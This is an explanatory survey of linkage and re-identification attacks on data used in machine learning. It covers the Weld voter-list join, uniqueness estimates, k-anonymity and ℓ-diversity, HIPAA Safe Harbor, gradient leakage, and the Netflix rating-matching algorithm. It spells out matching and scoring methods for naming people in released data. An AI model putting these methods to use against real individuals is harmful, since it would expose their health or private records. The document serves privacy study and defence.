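# Linkage attacks and data de-anonymisation in machine learning: the standard cases and how they are measured

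## What a linkage attack is and where a machine-learning pipeline is exposed to one

A linkage attack matches records that carry no names against other data about the same people. The attacker learns whom a record describes, or learns something new about a person. Researchers call identifying the person behind a record re-identification or de-anonymisation. Linkage attacks are older than machine learning, but machine learning creates many opportunities for them because developers collect data on individuals, share it and train models on it.

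A small invented case shows the mechanism. A sleep clinic deletes its patients' names, gives each patient a code and publishes the result for researchers:

| Code | Born | District | Job | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-01 | 1961 | Northgate | baker | sleep apnoea |
| K-02 | 1988 | Harbour | nurse | insomnia |
| K-03 | 1988 | Harbour | nurse | insomnia |
| K-04 | 1975 | Harbour | teacher | narcolepsy |

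A local choir keeps a members' page on its website:

| Name | Born | District | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines Moreau | 1975 | Harbour | teacher |
| Tom Adler | 1988 | Harbour | nurse |
| Ruth Bello | 1990 | Northgate | baker |

Only one row in the clinic table describes a teacher from Harbour born in 1975, and the choir has one such member, Ines Moreau. Anyone who compares the tables will suspect that she has narcolepsy. They may be wrong, since Harbour could have other teachers of that age, but the guess is worth checking.

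### Terms and general form

A *record* is everything a dataset holds about one person, here a single row. A *direct identifier*, such as a name or passport number, identifies the person by itself. Birth year, district and job are *quasi-identifiers*, because none of them identifies Ines Moreau alone but together they come close. *Auxiliary data* is whatever the attacker already knows or can get hold of. Here it is the choir page, but it could also be a neighbour's memory.

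The literature has no consistent definition of "quasi-identifier", according to *Anonymization*, a review by Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues (2024). A publisher who wants to protect the quasi-identifiers must first guess which columns an attacker could know, and is very unlikely to guess correctly for shopping baskets or viewing histories. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, dropped the fixed division between quasi-identifiers and other attributes. In their model, any value the attacker knows about a person works as an identifier for that person's record, though perhaps not for anyone else's. *Private Vulnerability Testing for User Oversharing* (2026) concludes more generally that an attribute's linkage risk depends on what other information is available and how common the attribute is. For example, knowing that someone is a baker does little to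 identify them in a town with many bakeries.

The clinic's table is *pseudonymised*, meaning that codes replace the direct identifiers and the rest of each record is unchanged. Practitioners have often treated such data as anonymous, which Gadotti and colleagues call a mistake. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *anonymous* data do not relate to an identified or identifiable person. Whether a person is identifiable depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, so the answer can depend on who holds the data. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that one dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another (Joshi, Brookes and Young, *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*, 2026). The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, took the same view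 in draft guidelines of July 2026. The final version is to replace a 2014 opinion, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, write the attack in a form general enough for everything that follows:

Π : (D_anon, D_aux) → (î, E)

Π is the attacker's procedure. It takes the anonymised data and the auxiliary data, and returns an identity hypothesis î and the evidence E from both sources that supports it. In the clinic example, î is "K-04 is Ines Moreau", and E is the clinic row and the choir entry, which agree on three values. The evidence matters because anyone can attach a random name to a row, so an attacker needs some reason to trust the match.

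Matching procedures differ in how much disagreement between records they tolerate. Gadotti and colleagues distinguish exact matching, which requires identical values in both sources, from robust matching, which scores similarity and so can link records despite a wrong date or a missing entry. Profiling attacks go further and link data from different periods through persistent habits, such as where a phone is usually located at night.

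### Three kinds of disclosure

Naming the record is only one way to lose privacy. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, sets out the usual division:

- **Identity disclosure:** the attacker ties a record to the person it describes, as with Ines Moreau.
- **Attribute disclosure:** the attacker learns a confidential value about a person, such as a diagnosis or an income.
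- **Membership disclosure:** the attacker learns that a person's data were in the dataset at all.

Each can happen without the others. Tom Adler matches two clinic rows, K-02 and K-03, and the tables don't show which, if either, is his. Both rows have the same diagnosis, so if he was a patient, the attacker learns that he has insomnia without identifying his record. If the clinic had left out the diagnosis column, a correct match on Ines Moreau would not have revealed which illness she had.

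Domingo-Ferrer regards membership as the weakest of the three, except when being in the dataset is itself revealing. Everyone in the clinic's data has a sleep disorder, so learning that Ines Moreau is among them reveals that she has one, even if the dataset has no column for illness.

### What each stage of the pipeline exposes

**Collected records.** The pipeline starts with rows about people, often still under their names, and the more an organisation collects about each person, the easier the rows are to match. Gadotti and colleagues contrast the first US census of 1790, which asked four questions, with the data broker Acxiom, which claims to hold about 1,500 pieces of information per consumer. With that many columns, there are far more possible combinations than people, and most records are unique. EDPB (2026) likewise expects re-identification to succeed more often against detailed records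 with many attributes. The organisation may also already hold a file to match the records against. Powar and Beresford (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of linkage attacks, give the example of a payroll, which is a complete register of a workplace. An unsigned staff survey on the same server could then be linked to named employees.

**Shared training and contest datasets.** Sharing a dataset gives people outside the organisation access to individual records. In 2006, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov matched some subscribers' records to named accounts on a film website. They argue that adding enough error to the data to prevent such matching would also ruin it for the research it was meant to serve.

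Some developers keep the raw records where they are and share only numbers computed from them. In federated learning, for example, many phones or hospitals train one model together by sending updates to a central server. These updates are computed from gradients. A gradient lists, for every adjustable weight in the model, how fast the error on some training examples would change if that weight changed. Sometimes those examples can be recovered exactly from the gradient. Suppose the model's first layer computes Wx + b from an input record x. For a single example, the gradient for the weights W is δxᵀ and the gradient for the biases b is δ, where δ is the error signal at the layer's output. Dividing any row of the weight gradient by the matching nonzero entry of δ gives x, the original record. Averaging gradients over many examples mixes the records together and makes them much harder to separate.

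An attacker may be able to learn about a person without their record, by inferring broad properties of the training set. Domingo-Ferrer generally doubts that this kind of inference harms anyone in particular, but makes an exception for a phone that trains on its owner's health measurements, because a property of that dataset is also a property of the owner.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for an item, such as a text, a face or a history of behaviour. Similar items get embeddings that are close together, so the distance between two embeddings can be used to score how well the items match. Gadotti and colleagues point out that an attacker can train the embedding model on public data and then use it to re-identify people in a different but similar dataset. Researchers have done this with chess players' moves.

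A released model contains weights rather than rows of data, so an attacker can't look up records directly. Membership inference attacks test whether a given person's record was in the training data. Other attacks try to recover the data itself. For example, language models have produced names and social security numbers from their training text.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Domingo-Ferrer objects to regulation that treats publishing a model like publishing its training data. He argues that an attacker could be certain that a matching record belongs to a particular neighbour only if the training data covered the whole population, which is very rare. Gadotti and colleagues agree that many attacks rest on strong assumptions, but they warn that an attack with a poor average success rate can still identify a few unusual people with confidence. Certainty seems too strict a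 test for harm, since an employer or a blackmailer may act on much less. Domingo-Ferrer's distinction still holds, though, because any reader can see a published row, while only someone who can mount a successful attack can expose a row in the training set.

A developer can train a generator on real records and share the synthetic data it produces instead. Partially synthetic data replace only the columns the publisher considers sensitive and keep the rest of each real record, so linkage works much as before. Fully synthetic data contain no real person's row, but they can still leak information about people in the training set, for example when synthetic records fall closer to those people than to similar people outside it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of synthetic images, distinguishes between releasing the generator, the images, and a classifier trained on the images, because each allows different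 attacks.

**User logs.** Users of a running system create new records by searching, clicking and typing. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about twenty million search queries from more than 650,000 users, with each account name replaced by a code. Because the code linked all of a user's searches and some searches contained identifying details, journalists were able to trace one user by name. Chat logs also link each user's entries, which contain more text than search queries, and Ko and colleagues show that language-model agents can now do some of this tracing.

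### Information in bits

An attacker needs log₂ N bits of information to pick out one person from N equally likely candidates, where each bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of remaining candidates. That is roughly 33 bits for a world of about eight billion people and about 19 bits for the 480,189 subscribers in the Netflix data. Narayanan and Shmatikov give the 19-bit figure as the attacker's starting uncertainty.

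A fact that is true of a fraction p of the candidates supplies −log₂ p bits of identifying information. The digital-rights group EFF calculated some examples using the world population of 2007. A birthday without the year supplies 8.5 bits. Living in the Beverly Hills postcode 90210, which has 21,733 residents, supplies 18.2 bits, and living in a Louisville postcode with 452 residents supplies 23.8. The same column can therefore reveal far more about one person than about another.

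Bits of identifying information from different facts can be added together only when the facts are independent. A person's star sign gives 3.6 bits on its own, but none to someone who already knows their birthday.

Suppose an attacker knows two films that a Netflix subscriber rated, each rated by one subscriber in a thousand. If the choices are independent, the two facts supply almost 20 bits, slightly more than the 19 required, but other subscribers may still match. The expected number of others who rated both films is 480,188 divided by a million, or about 0.48, so the chance that nobody else did is roughly 62%. The true chance would be lower, because people who rate one obscure film are more likely to have rated a similar one.

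*33 Bits of Nonsense* (2011), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, raises a more basic objection to counting bits, which is that campaigners treat 33 bits as if they were a name. A record can be recognised as unique without anyone knowing that it belongs to Bob. A favourite colour identifies someone only if another source links colours to names and no one else likes the same colour. This objection is right, and it is why the general form above has two inputs. Bits measure how much the known facts narrow down whose record it could be, but not whether the attacker has a named source containing those facts.

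### Breaches as data linkage

Powar and Beresford try to describe all of these breaches in the same terms. They searched the literature, drew an initial sample of 418 papers and classified 94 attacks. They start from record linkage, the practice of joining files about the same people, which medical and social scientists have studied since 1946. On their account, an attacker assembles an *identifying record*, adding facts to it with every linkage. The record consists of those facts and the claim that all of them are true of at least one person.

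They judge the result by two quantities, written (ã, c). The first is the estimated size of the anonymity set, the group of people the facts fit. The second is the attacker's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the facts belong together. Once the attacker has written "Ines Moreau" and "narcolepsy" into one record, ã is 1 because the record names her, and only c reflects any doubt about the match. If Harbour has three teachers born in 1975, each equally likely to be the patient, c is one third. If the attacker knows that she is in the table and that its entries are accurate, c is 1.

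The two numbers also distinguish being 70% confident that all N members of a group have a disease, which gives (N, 0.7), from being certain that 70% of them have it, which gives (0.7N, 1).

What counts as success depends on the attacker's aim, and Powar and Beresford define nine of these "intents":

| Intent | What the attacker starts with | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Class attribute inference | A description of a group | A new fact about the group |
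| Targeted attribute inference | A known person | A new fact about that person |
| Class membership estimation | A description of a group | Showing that people in the dataset fit it |
| Singling out | Nothing | A record that describes one person |
| Untargeted re-identification | Nothing | The same, plus details useful for linking elsewhere |
| Individual profiling | A description | Showing that exactly one person in the dataset fits it |
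| Membership inference | A known person | Showing that the person is in the dataset |
| Nosy targeted re-identification | A person known to be in the dataset | A new fact about that person |
| Blind targeted re-identification | A person who may or may not be in the dataset | Membership and a new fact |

They also record whether an attack can reach a few outliers, many people, or everyone in the dataset. The AOL case was an untargeted attack that reached only outliers. They class the Netflix attack as blind, targeted, and repeatable on many subscribers.

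The scheme is useful mainly because it keeps people from confusing different kinds of attack when they argue about risk. For example, "almost nobody was re-identified" is a fair reply to a claim about mass attacks, but it doesn't reassure a person whom someone set out to find. However, the scheme is so broad that class attribute inference includes many ordinary statistics, such as the finding that nurses sleep badly. Powar and Beresford themselves say that their two attribute-inference intents are not true re-identifications. Whether such a finding is a breach depends on how much it adds to what the attacker could have guessed anyway, which (ã, c) alone cannot show.

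Powar and Beresford conclude that, in practice, protecting a dataset means managing risk. To rule out every linkage, a publisher would have to know what all other datasets contain, including ones that do not exist yet. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probabilities of what is released, does not require this knowledge. Powar and Beresford still count it as risk management because whoever applies it must choose how much leakage to allow.

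## Joining two tables on birth date, sex and postcode

The Group Insurance Commission buys health insurance for Massachusetts state employees. In the 1990s it held data on about 135,000 employees and family members, with nearly a hundred fields for each medical visit. The commission removed names and addresses, which it believed made the data anonymous, then gave one copy to researchers and sold another to industry. Both copies still contained every patient's full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code (the US postcode).

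In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, a graduate student in computer science at MIT, looked for Governor William Weld in the insurance data. His birth date and his home address in Cambridge were public. She paid twenty dollars for the city's voter registration list, which gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex. According to *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002), six people on the list had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney recalls in *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* that the insurance data also had only one patient with those three values. Joining the two tables therefore put the governor's name on a record of diagnoses, procedures and medications.

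### How many people have a combination to themselves

*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) explains why such matches are common by counting combinations. The Cambridge list covered five ZIP codes, two sexes and birth dates over about 100 years, which makes 5 × 2 × 365 × 100 = 365,000 possible combinations. The list had only 54,805 voters, so most combinations had no voter. If voters were distributed among the combinations at random, about 86% of voters would have a combination that no other voter shared. The real share would be lower because some ages and ZIP codes have more voters than others.

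Sweeney estimated from 1990 census data that 87% of the US population, or 216 million of 248 million people, were probably unique on ZIP code, sex and full birth date. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, got lower figures of 61% with the 1990 census and 63% with the 2000 census for the same three fields.

The 2000 census tables show how many men and women of each age live in a ZIP code, but not their birthdays. Golle assumed that births spread evenly over the year. Take a group of n people of the same sex and birth year in one ZIP code. A member of the group is unique if none of the other n − 1 people has the same birthday. Each of them has a different birthday with probability 364/365, so the expected share of unique people in the group is

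(364/365)^(n−1)

About 76% of people are unique in a group of 100, and about 44% in a group of 300. The share drops below half at 254 people. The formula does not account for twins, who can share all three fields.

Golle could not explain the gap between his figures and Sweeney's 87%, because he lacked details of how she had collected and analysed the data. He suggested that the 1990 census was partly responsible, because the complete count was not available by ZIP code and the sample data available by ZIP code gave ages only in five-year groups.

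Sweeney's counting rule probably explains more of the gap. She divided the residents of each ZIP code into age bands and compared the size of each band with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. For ages 19 to 24 there are 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. If a band had no more people than combinations, she counted everyone in it as probably unique; otherwise she counted nobody. But if 4,380 people fall at random on 4,380 combinations, only about 37% of them are unique. The rule undercounts in larger bands, where some people are unique but none are counted. That may be why the two estimates for whole counties are much closer, at 18% (Sweeney) and 14.8% (Golle). Sweeney later described the 87% as an upper bound, and 63% is the safer figure to quote.

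Making the birth date less precise has a far larger effect than the choice between those estimates. These are Golle's results for 2000, for an attacker who also knows the person's sex:

| Birth date given as | Unique within ZIP code | Unique within county |
|---|---|---|
| Year, month and day | 63.3% | 14.8% |
| Year and month | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Year only | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The drop is so steep because using months instead of days changes 364/365 in the formula to 11/12, which cuts the expected share of unique people in a group of 100 from 76% to about 0.02%. The 4.2% who remain unique must mostly live in places with very few people of their age.

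People who are not unique may still have the same details as only a few others. With a full birth date, sex and county, 43.6% of Americans are in a group of five or fewer. The risk is lowest around age 20, because students are concentrated in college towns, and rises quickly after 50, so Golle advises much greater care with the medical data of elderly people. The largest group of men he found was 21-year-olds in the ZIP code of Camp Pendleton, California, where each man's details matched those of 4,099 others.

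### What an incomplete voter list can prove

These percentages describe people who are unique in the whole population, but a voter list covers only part of it. The epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones (2012) argues in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* that this undermines the most famous result in the field. About 99,000 people lived in Cambridge at the time, and the list had 55% of them. Many of the missing were children, but about 35% of adults were missing too. A hospital record that matches exactly one voter could therefore belong to someone who never registered. If one unlisted person has the same birth date, sex and ZIP code as that voter, the match has at most a 50% chance of being correct.

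Paul Ohm, a law professor whose account of the case many others have repeated, wrote that Cambridge had "54,000 residents". That is roughly the number of voters, so the mistake hides the gap between voters and residents that Barth-Jones points to.

Barth-Jones estimates the chance that Weld's match was unique. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in Weld's ZIP code. By Golle's method, the chance that none of the other 173 shared Weld's birthday is about 62%. This figure is too low, because the voter list had already ruled out the registered men. If 35% of the 174 were unregistered, only about 61 men could have made the match ambiguous, and the chance that none of them shared Weld's birthday is about 85%.

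Barth-Jones argues that people could be sure the record was Weld's because Weld was famous. In May 1996 he collapsed on stage at a graduation ceremony, and newspapers reported the hospital, the tests and the diagnosis. Anyone could have found his record from those details alone. When the writer Andy Oram put this objection to Sweeney, in *Assessing the real risks of re-identifying patient data* (2012), she answered that she hadn't needed to know anything about Weld's illness, and that the combination of birth date, sex and postcode is unique for most Americans.

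Her answer doesn't fully address the objection, because being unique in most cases doesn't prove that one particular match is right. A better reply is that Weld had state insurance as governor, so an attacker could know that he was in the data. If only one patient there had his birth date, sex and ZIP code, and the entries were accurate, that patient was Weld, no matter how many unregistered men shared his birthday. The attacker wouldn't need the voter list or the news about his diagnosis.

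Barth-Jones's objection applies fully to a different attacker, who starts with the hospital data and tries to name strangers in it. That attacker usually can't know which residents are in the data, so has to consider that a record may belong to someone missing from the voter list.

The dispute has lasted partly because the original attack was so poorly documented. Khaled El Emam, a health-privacy researcher, told Oram that the attack had become "privacy folklore", with several versions circulating. Sweeney writes that more than 20 academic publications rejected the Weld example and her related analyses.

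### A test with checked answers

Sweeney, Abu and Winn (2013) returned to the question in *Identifying Participants in the Personal Genome Project by Name*, using data whose answers could be checked. Volunteers in the Personal Genome Project publish their DNA and health information online. In September 2011, 579 of the project's 1,130 public profiles included a full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code.

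The researchers looked for names in three ways:

- **Voter records:** they bought a sample of registrations from a data broker, and 130 profiles matched exactly one voter.
- **A public-records website:** 156 profiles matched exactly one person.
- **File names:** some volunteers had uploaded compressed DNA files, and the uncompressed file had the owner's name in its title. This gave 103 names.

After removing overlaps, the researchers reported names for 241 of the 579 profiles (42%). The project's staff checked the names against their own records and found that 84% were correct, or up to 97% if nicknames such as Jim for James counted as matches.

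The 42% overstates how often birth date, sex and ZIP code identified someone, since some of the names came from the file titles. The size of the overstatement is unclear because the paper's breakdown by method adds up to 286 names, not 241. The voter matches are easier to interpret. Of the 130, 121 were correct, which is 93% of the matches and 21% of the usable profiles.

This is the best evidence on Barth-Jones's objection. Sweeney and colleagues estimated that their sample contained only 72% of registered voters, yet few matches were wrong, and they attributed most of the errors to nicknames. In this test, gaps in the list mainly reduced the number of matches and seldom produced wrong ones. Some profiles were several years old, so matches were also lost because people had moved house.

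The volunteers were not typical patients. Madeleine Ball of the project, commenting on Schneier (2013), *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, objected that the project calls itself "non-anonymous" and tells volunteers to expect to be identified. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices*, responded that no expert would consider a public file with full birth dates, sex and five-digit ZIP codes de-identified. That fairly describes good practice, but the insurance commission had released exactly those fields believing they were safe.

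### k-anonymity and ℓ-diversity

Sweeney's remedy was to make the join ambiguous. A table is *k-anonymous* if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least k rows. A publisher can achieve this by withholding values or making them coarser, such as by giving a birth year instead of a birth date. A voter who matches one row then matches at least k rows, and the attacker can't tell which is the voter's.

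Sweeney applied the requirement to the released table because a publisher can count the rows in it. She assumed the publisher can pick out the quasi-identifiers, which is unrealistic for data with many columns.

*ℓ-Diversity*, by Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, illustrates the idea with twelve patients of a fictional hospital. The paper's 4-anonymous table is condensed below, with one line for every four patients. Each asterisk replaces a digit, and the hospital has withheld everyone's nationality.

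| ZIP code | Age | Conditions of the four patients |
|---|---|---|
| 130** | under 30 | heart disease, heart disease, viral infection, viral infection |
| 1485* | 40 or over | cancer, heart disease, viral infection, viral infection |
| 130** | 30–39 | cancer, cancer, cancer, cancer |

Bob is 31 and lives in ZIP code 13053. His neighbour saw an ambulance take him to this hospital, so she knows that he is one of the four patients on the last line. She can't tell which one, but all four have cancer, so she learns his diagnosis. This is attribute disclosure, as with Tom Adler in the sleep clinic's table. A larger k doesn't rule it out, because even a hundred patients can share a diagnosis.

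Groups like Bob's can easily arise by chance. Machanavajjhala and colleagues consider 60,000 records in groups of five, with three equally common diagnoses. All five people in a group have the same diagnosis with probability 3 × (1/3)⁵ = 1/81. About 148 of the 12,000 groups would therefore reveal the diagnosis of everyone in them, or about 740 people.

Outside knowledge can also reveal a person's diagnosis when the group contains more than one. Umeko is 21, Japanese and from ZIP code 13068, so she is on the first line and has either heart disease or a viral infection. An attacker who knows that heart disease is very rare among Japanese people will conclude that she has the infection.

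*ℓ-diversity* adds a condition on the sensitive column: every group must contain at least ℓ "well-represented" values. Regrouping the same twelve patients gives a 3-diverse table:

| ZIP code | Age | Conditions of the four patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1305* | 40 or under | heart disease, viral infection, cancer, cancer |
| 1485* | over 40 | cancer, heart disease, viral infection, viral infection |
| 1306* | 40 or under | heart disease, viral infection, cancer, cancer |

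Bob's neighbour can no longer be sure that Bob has cancer, although half of Bob's group does. Someone who rules out heart disease for Umeko still can't tell whether the condition is an infection or cancer. In general, an attacker must rule out at least ℓ − 1 conditions to be certain of the one that remains.

One way to define "well-represented" precisely is by entropy, which measures how evenly the values are spread. If p is the share of a group that has a given condition, the group's entropy is −Σ p log p, which must be at least log ℓ. Each group in the second table has shares of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. Since 2^1.5 is about 2.8, the table is only 2.8-diverse by this stricter measure.

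Some tables can't meet the condition. If 90% of a clinic's patients have heart problems and the rest all have one other illness, no grouping achieves even ℓ = 2 under the entropy definition. The publisher would have to decide that some diagnoses, such as heart problems at a heart clinic, don't need protection.

### The HIPAA Safe Harbor rule

US health officials responded to the Weld case with a fixed list of fields to remove. When they proposed privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), they cited Sweeney's Cambridge work. The rules took effect in 2003. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* sets out the list, known as *Safe Harbor*. A hospital or insurer must remove 18 kinds of identifier, mostly direct ones such as names, phone numbers and Social Security numbers. Two of the requirements block the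 join that found Weld:

- **Dates:** only the year may remain in birth, admission and discharge dates, and everyone aged 90 or over goes into a single category.
- **Places:** nothing smaller than a state may remain, except the first three digits of a ZIP code. If 20,000 people or fewer live in the area with those digits, they become 000.

The holder must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining data could identify someone. Alternatively, an organisation can keep more detail if a qualified expert documents that the risk of identification is "very small", which HHS does not define numerically.

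The rule works well against the attack it was written for. Barth-Jones calculates that Weld would now share his birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code with 7,299 other people. Sweeney told a federal advisory group in 2007 that 0.04% of Americans were unique on those fields. In 2011 a team working for HHS tried to identify about 15,000 hospital patients from Safe Harbor data, using commercial records that cost more than a voter list. The hospital system checked the suspected matches and found that only two were correct.

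Sweeney objects that this kind of test repeats her old attack on data from which the rule has already removed the fields the attack needs. A different attack might do better, because Safe Harbor leaves in diagnoses and procedures, which an attacker can also match on. Princeton CITP's *No silver bullet* goes further and argues that attempts to quantify how well de-identification works are unscientific. That seems too sweeping for the 2011 test, whose answers were checked, but its result of two matches in 15,000 applies to only one method of attack.

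The "actual knowledge" condition covers some identifying details that the list leaves out. HHS gives the example of a patient who had an unusually large number of babies at once, where the hospital knows the press reported the birth. But a hospital does not have "actual knowledge" merely because it knows of published re-identification methods, and it need not assume that recipients will use them.

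Sweeney matched newspaper stories to hospital records in Washington State. HIPAA does not bind states when they collect and sell hospital data, and Washington sold a file of 648,384 hospital stays from 2011 for $50. The file included five-digit ZIP codes and ages in months. Sweeney collected stories about people in hospital, mostly after road accidents and assaults. The stories usually gave a name, age, home town, hospital and cause of injury. She translated the causes into hospital diagnosis codes and searched the file for records that fitted. Of 81 cases, 35 matched exactly one record, and a third party confirmed that all 35 matches were correct.

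The five-digit ZIP codes and exact ages made the search easier than it would be under Safe Harbor, so the 43% success rate doesn't apply to data that follow the rule. Washington afterwards restricted the full file to applicants who pass a review. Anyone else can download summary tables, or pay $50 and sign an agreement to get a version with fewer fields.

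## Matching sparse records of what people watched, bought or clicked

A hospital can remove birth dates and ZIP codes because it knows which columns a voter list contains. A table of viewing or shopping histories has a column for every film or product on offer, which means thousands for a film service and millions for a large online shop. A person's colleague, partner or blog readers may each know a few of that person's entries, but rarely the same ones, so the publisher can't tell which columns to remove. The best-known attack on such data is Narayanan and Shmatikov's attack on the Netflix Prize ratings.

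### Sparsity and the long tail

Almost every cell in a table of this kind is empty. The 480,189 subscribers in the Netflix data had rated an average of about 209 films each. Narayanan and Shmatikov measure how similar two subscribers' records are by

Sim(r, r′) = films on which r and r′ agree / films that appear in either record

"Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets" calls a dataset *sparse* if few records have a close neighbour. Formally, a dataset is (ε, δ)-sparse if the probability that a randomly chosen record has a neighbour with similarity above ε is at most δ. In the Netflix data, the vast majority of subscribers had no neighbour with similarity above 0.5, even when the comparison used only which films they had rated and ignored the stars and dates.

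The cause is the *long tail*. A few films have very large audiences, many have small ones, and nearly everyone has rated some of the less popular films.

| Films outside the | Subscribers who rated at least 1 | At least 5 | At least 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most rated | 100% | 97% | 93% |
| 500 most rated | 99% | 90% | 80% |
| 1,000 most rated | 97% | 83% | 70% |

k-anonymity is impractical for sparse records because it requires groups of at least k identical rows. For example, two subscribers who have each rated 200 films and whose similarity is just under 0.5 have at most 133 films in common. To make their rows identical by deletion, a publisher would have to remove at least 67 films from each, a third of the data. That would achieve only k = 2, and the star ratings and dates would still differ. *Privacy Preservation by Disassociation* (2012) describes the resulting information loss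 as huge. A weaker guarantee, kᵐ-anonymity, requires only that any m items an attacker might know match at least k records, but the publisher has to guess m.

*Provable De-anonymization of Large Datasets with Sparse Dimensions* (Datta, Sharma and Sinha, 2012) concludes that any column can act as a quasi-identifier, so protecting a fixed list of them doesn't help. But a single film rarely identifies anyone, because all but the rarest films have ratings from hundreds of subscribers.

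### Weighing agreements by rarity

The idea of combining many weak clues is much older than the Netflix attack. In *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, a look back at their attack, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) trace the idea to the statisticians who developed record linkage. In 1959 Howard Newcombe and colleagues gave more weight to agreement on rare values when they linked vital records. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter turned this into a general theory in 1969.

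The Fellegi–Sunter method compares two records field by field. Let m be the probability that a field agrees when both records describe the same person, and u the probability that it agrees when they describe different people. An agreement adds log₂(m/u) to the pair's score, and a disagreement adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. Pairs that score above an upper threshold count as matches, those below a lower threshold count as non-matches, and a clerk checks those in between.

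Suppose a person who mentions having seen a film has it in their record 90% of the time, so m is 0.9. If the film is a blockbuster that 40% of subscribers have rated, finding it in a candidate's record adds 1.2 bits of evidence for a match. If one subscriber in 10,000 has rated it, finding it adds 13.1 bits. An attacker looking for one person among 480,189 starts with odds of 480,188 to 1 against any given record, or about −18.9 bits. Two of the obscure films would bring the odds to about 169 to 1 in favour, if the two choices are independent. The attacker would need 17 matching blockbusters to reach even odds.

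### The Netflix algorithm

Narayanan and Shmatikov's algorithm compares what the attacker knows with every released record. It tolerates small errors: in the basic version, a film counts as an agreement if the rating and date are both within a set distance of what the attacker believes. Each agreement on film i then adds a weight

wt(i) = 1 / log |supp(i)|

where |supp(i)| is the number of subscribers who rated the film. They chose this weight because it worked in practice. It favours rare films less strongly than Fellegi and Sunter's does. A film with 100 raters counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000, whereas with m at 0.9 the older formula would make it count nearly six times as much. The algorithm also subtracts nothing when a film is missing, so one false memory does not rule out the right record.

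The attacker then has to decide whether the best-scoring record stands out enough to trust. Narayanan and Shmatikov use a ratio they call *eccentricity*:

(highest score − second-highest score) / standard deviation of all scores

The attacker names nobody if the gap between the best and second-best match scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores, is below a chosen threshold. "Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets" uses a threshold of 1.5 in its experiments. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

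Here is an invented example with three candidate records. A colleague has mentioned three films: A, which 100,000 subscribers have rated, B, with 1,000 raters, and C, with 100. With logarithms to base 10, the weights are 1/5, 1/3 and 1/2. (The base makes no difference to the eccentricity.)

| Record | A (0.20) | B (0.33) | C (0.50) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | yes | 0.83 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 0.53 |
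| 3 | yes | no | no | 0.20 |

Records 1 and 2 each agree on two films, and record 1 leads by 0.30 only because of the weights. The standard deviation is 0.26, so the eccentricity is 1.16 and the attacker abstains. Then the colleague mentions a fourth film, also with 100 raters, which appears only in record 1. The scores become 1.33, 0.53 and 0.20, and the eccentricity rises to 1.68. The attacker now accepts record 1, even though it lacks the blockbuster the colleague claimed to have seen.

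For the Netflix data, Narayanan and Shmatikov replaced the yes-or-no agreement with a gradual one. Each film's weight multiplies the sum of two terms, one for the rating and one for the date:

e^(−|rating difference| / 1.5) + e^(−|days apart| / 30)

The paper omits the minus signs and absolute values from the exponents, but the formula makes sense only with them. An exact rating contributes 1, a rating one star off contributes 0.51, and a date two weeks off contributes 0.63.

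### How many facts are enough

Narayanan and Shmatikov also proved a limit on how much an attacker needs to know. Their Theorem 1 concerns a simpler, unweighted algorithm, which keeps every record that agrees with all the known facts and picks one of them at random. Suppose the dataset has N records and the attacker knows m values chosen at random from the target's record, each accurate to within ε. If

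m ≥ (log N − log ε) / (−log(1 − δ))

then with probability at least 1 − ε, the attacker ends up with a record whose similarity to the target's is at least 1 − ε − δ.

To prove it, they call any record below that similarity a false match. A false match agrees with the target on less than a fraction 1 − δ of the target's values, so it agrees on m randomly chosen ones with probability at most (1 − δ)^m. The chance that at least one false match survives is no more than the sum of their separate chances, even if the records are not independent. This is called a union bound. There are at most N false matches, so the sum is at most N(1 − δ)^m, and the formula for m makes it no larger than ε. The target's own record always survives, so the attacker has something to pick, and with probability at least 1 − ε every surviving record is similar to the target.

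For the Netflix data, with N = 480,189, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, the bound is 25.5, so 26 facts are enough. Each additional fact halves the chance that a given wrong record still matches, so after 26 facts the chance that any wrong record matches is at most 480,189/2²⁶, or 0.7%. The bound grows only with the logarithm of N, so a dataset covering eight billion people would require 40 facts.

One step of the proof needs a correction. Suppose the target has rated 20 films, and a heavy user has given those 20 the same ratings and also rated 180 others. Sim divides by all 200 films and gives a similarity of 0.1, so the heavy user's record counts as a false match even though it agrees with everything an attacker could know about the target. Datta and colleagues instead divide by the number of films in the target's record, which gives a similarity of 1 and makes the step valid. Their measure also reflects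 harm better, since anyone who picked the heavy user's record by mistake would still learn all 20 of the target's ratings.

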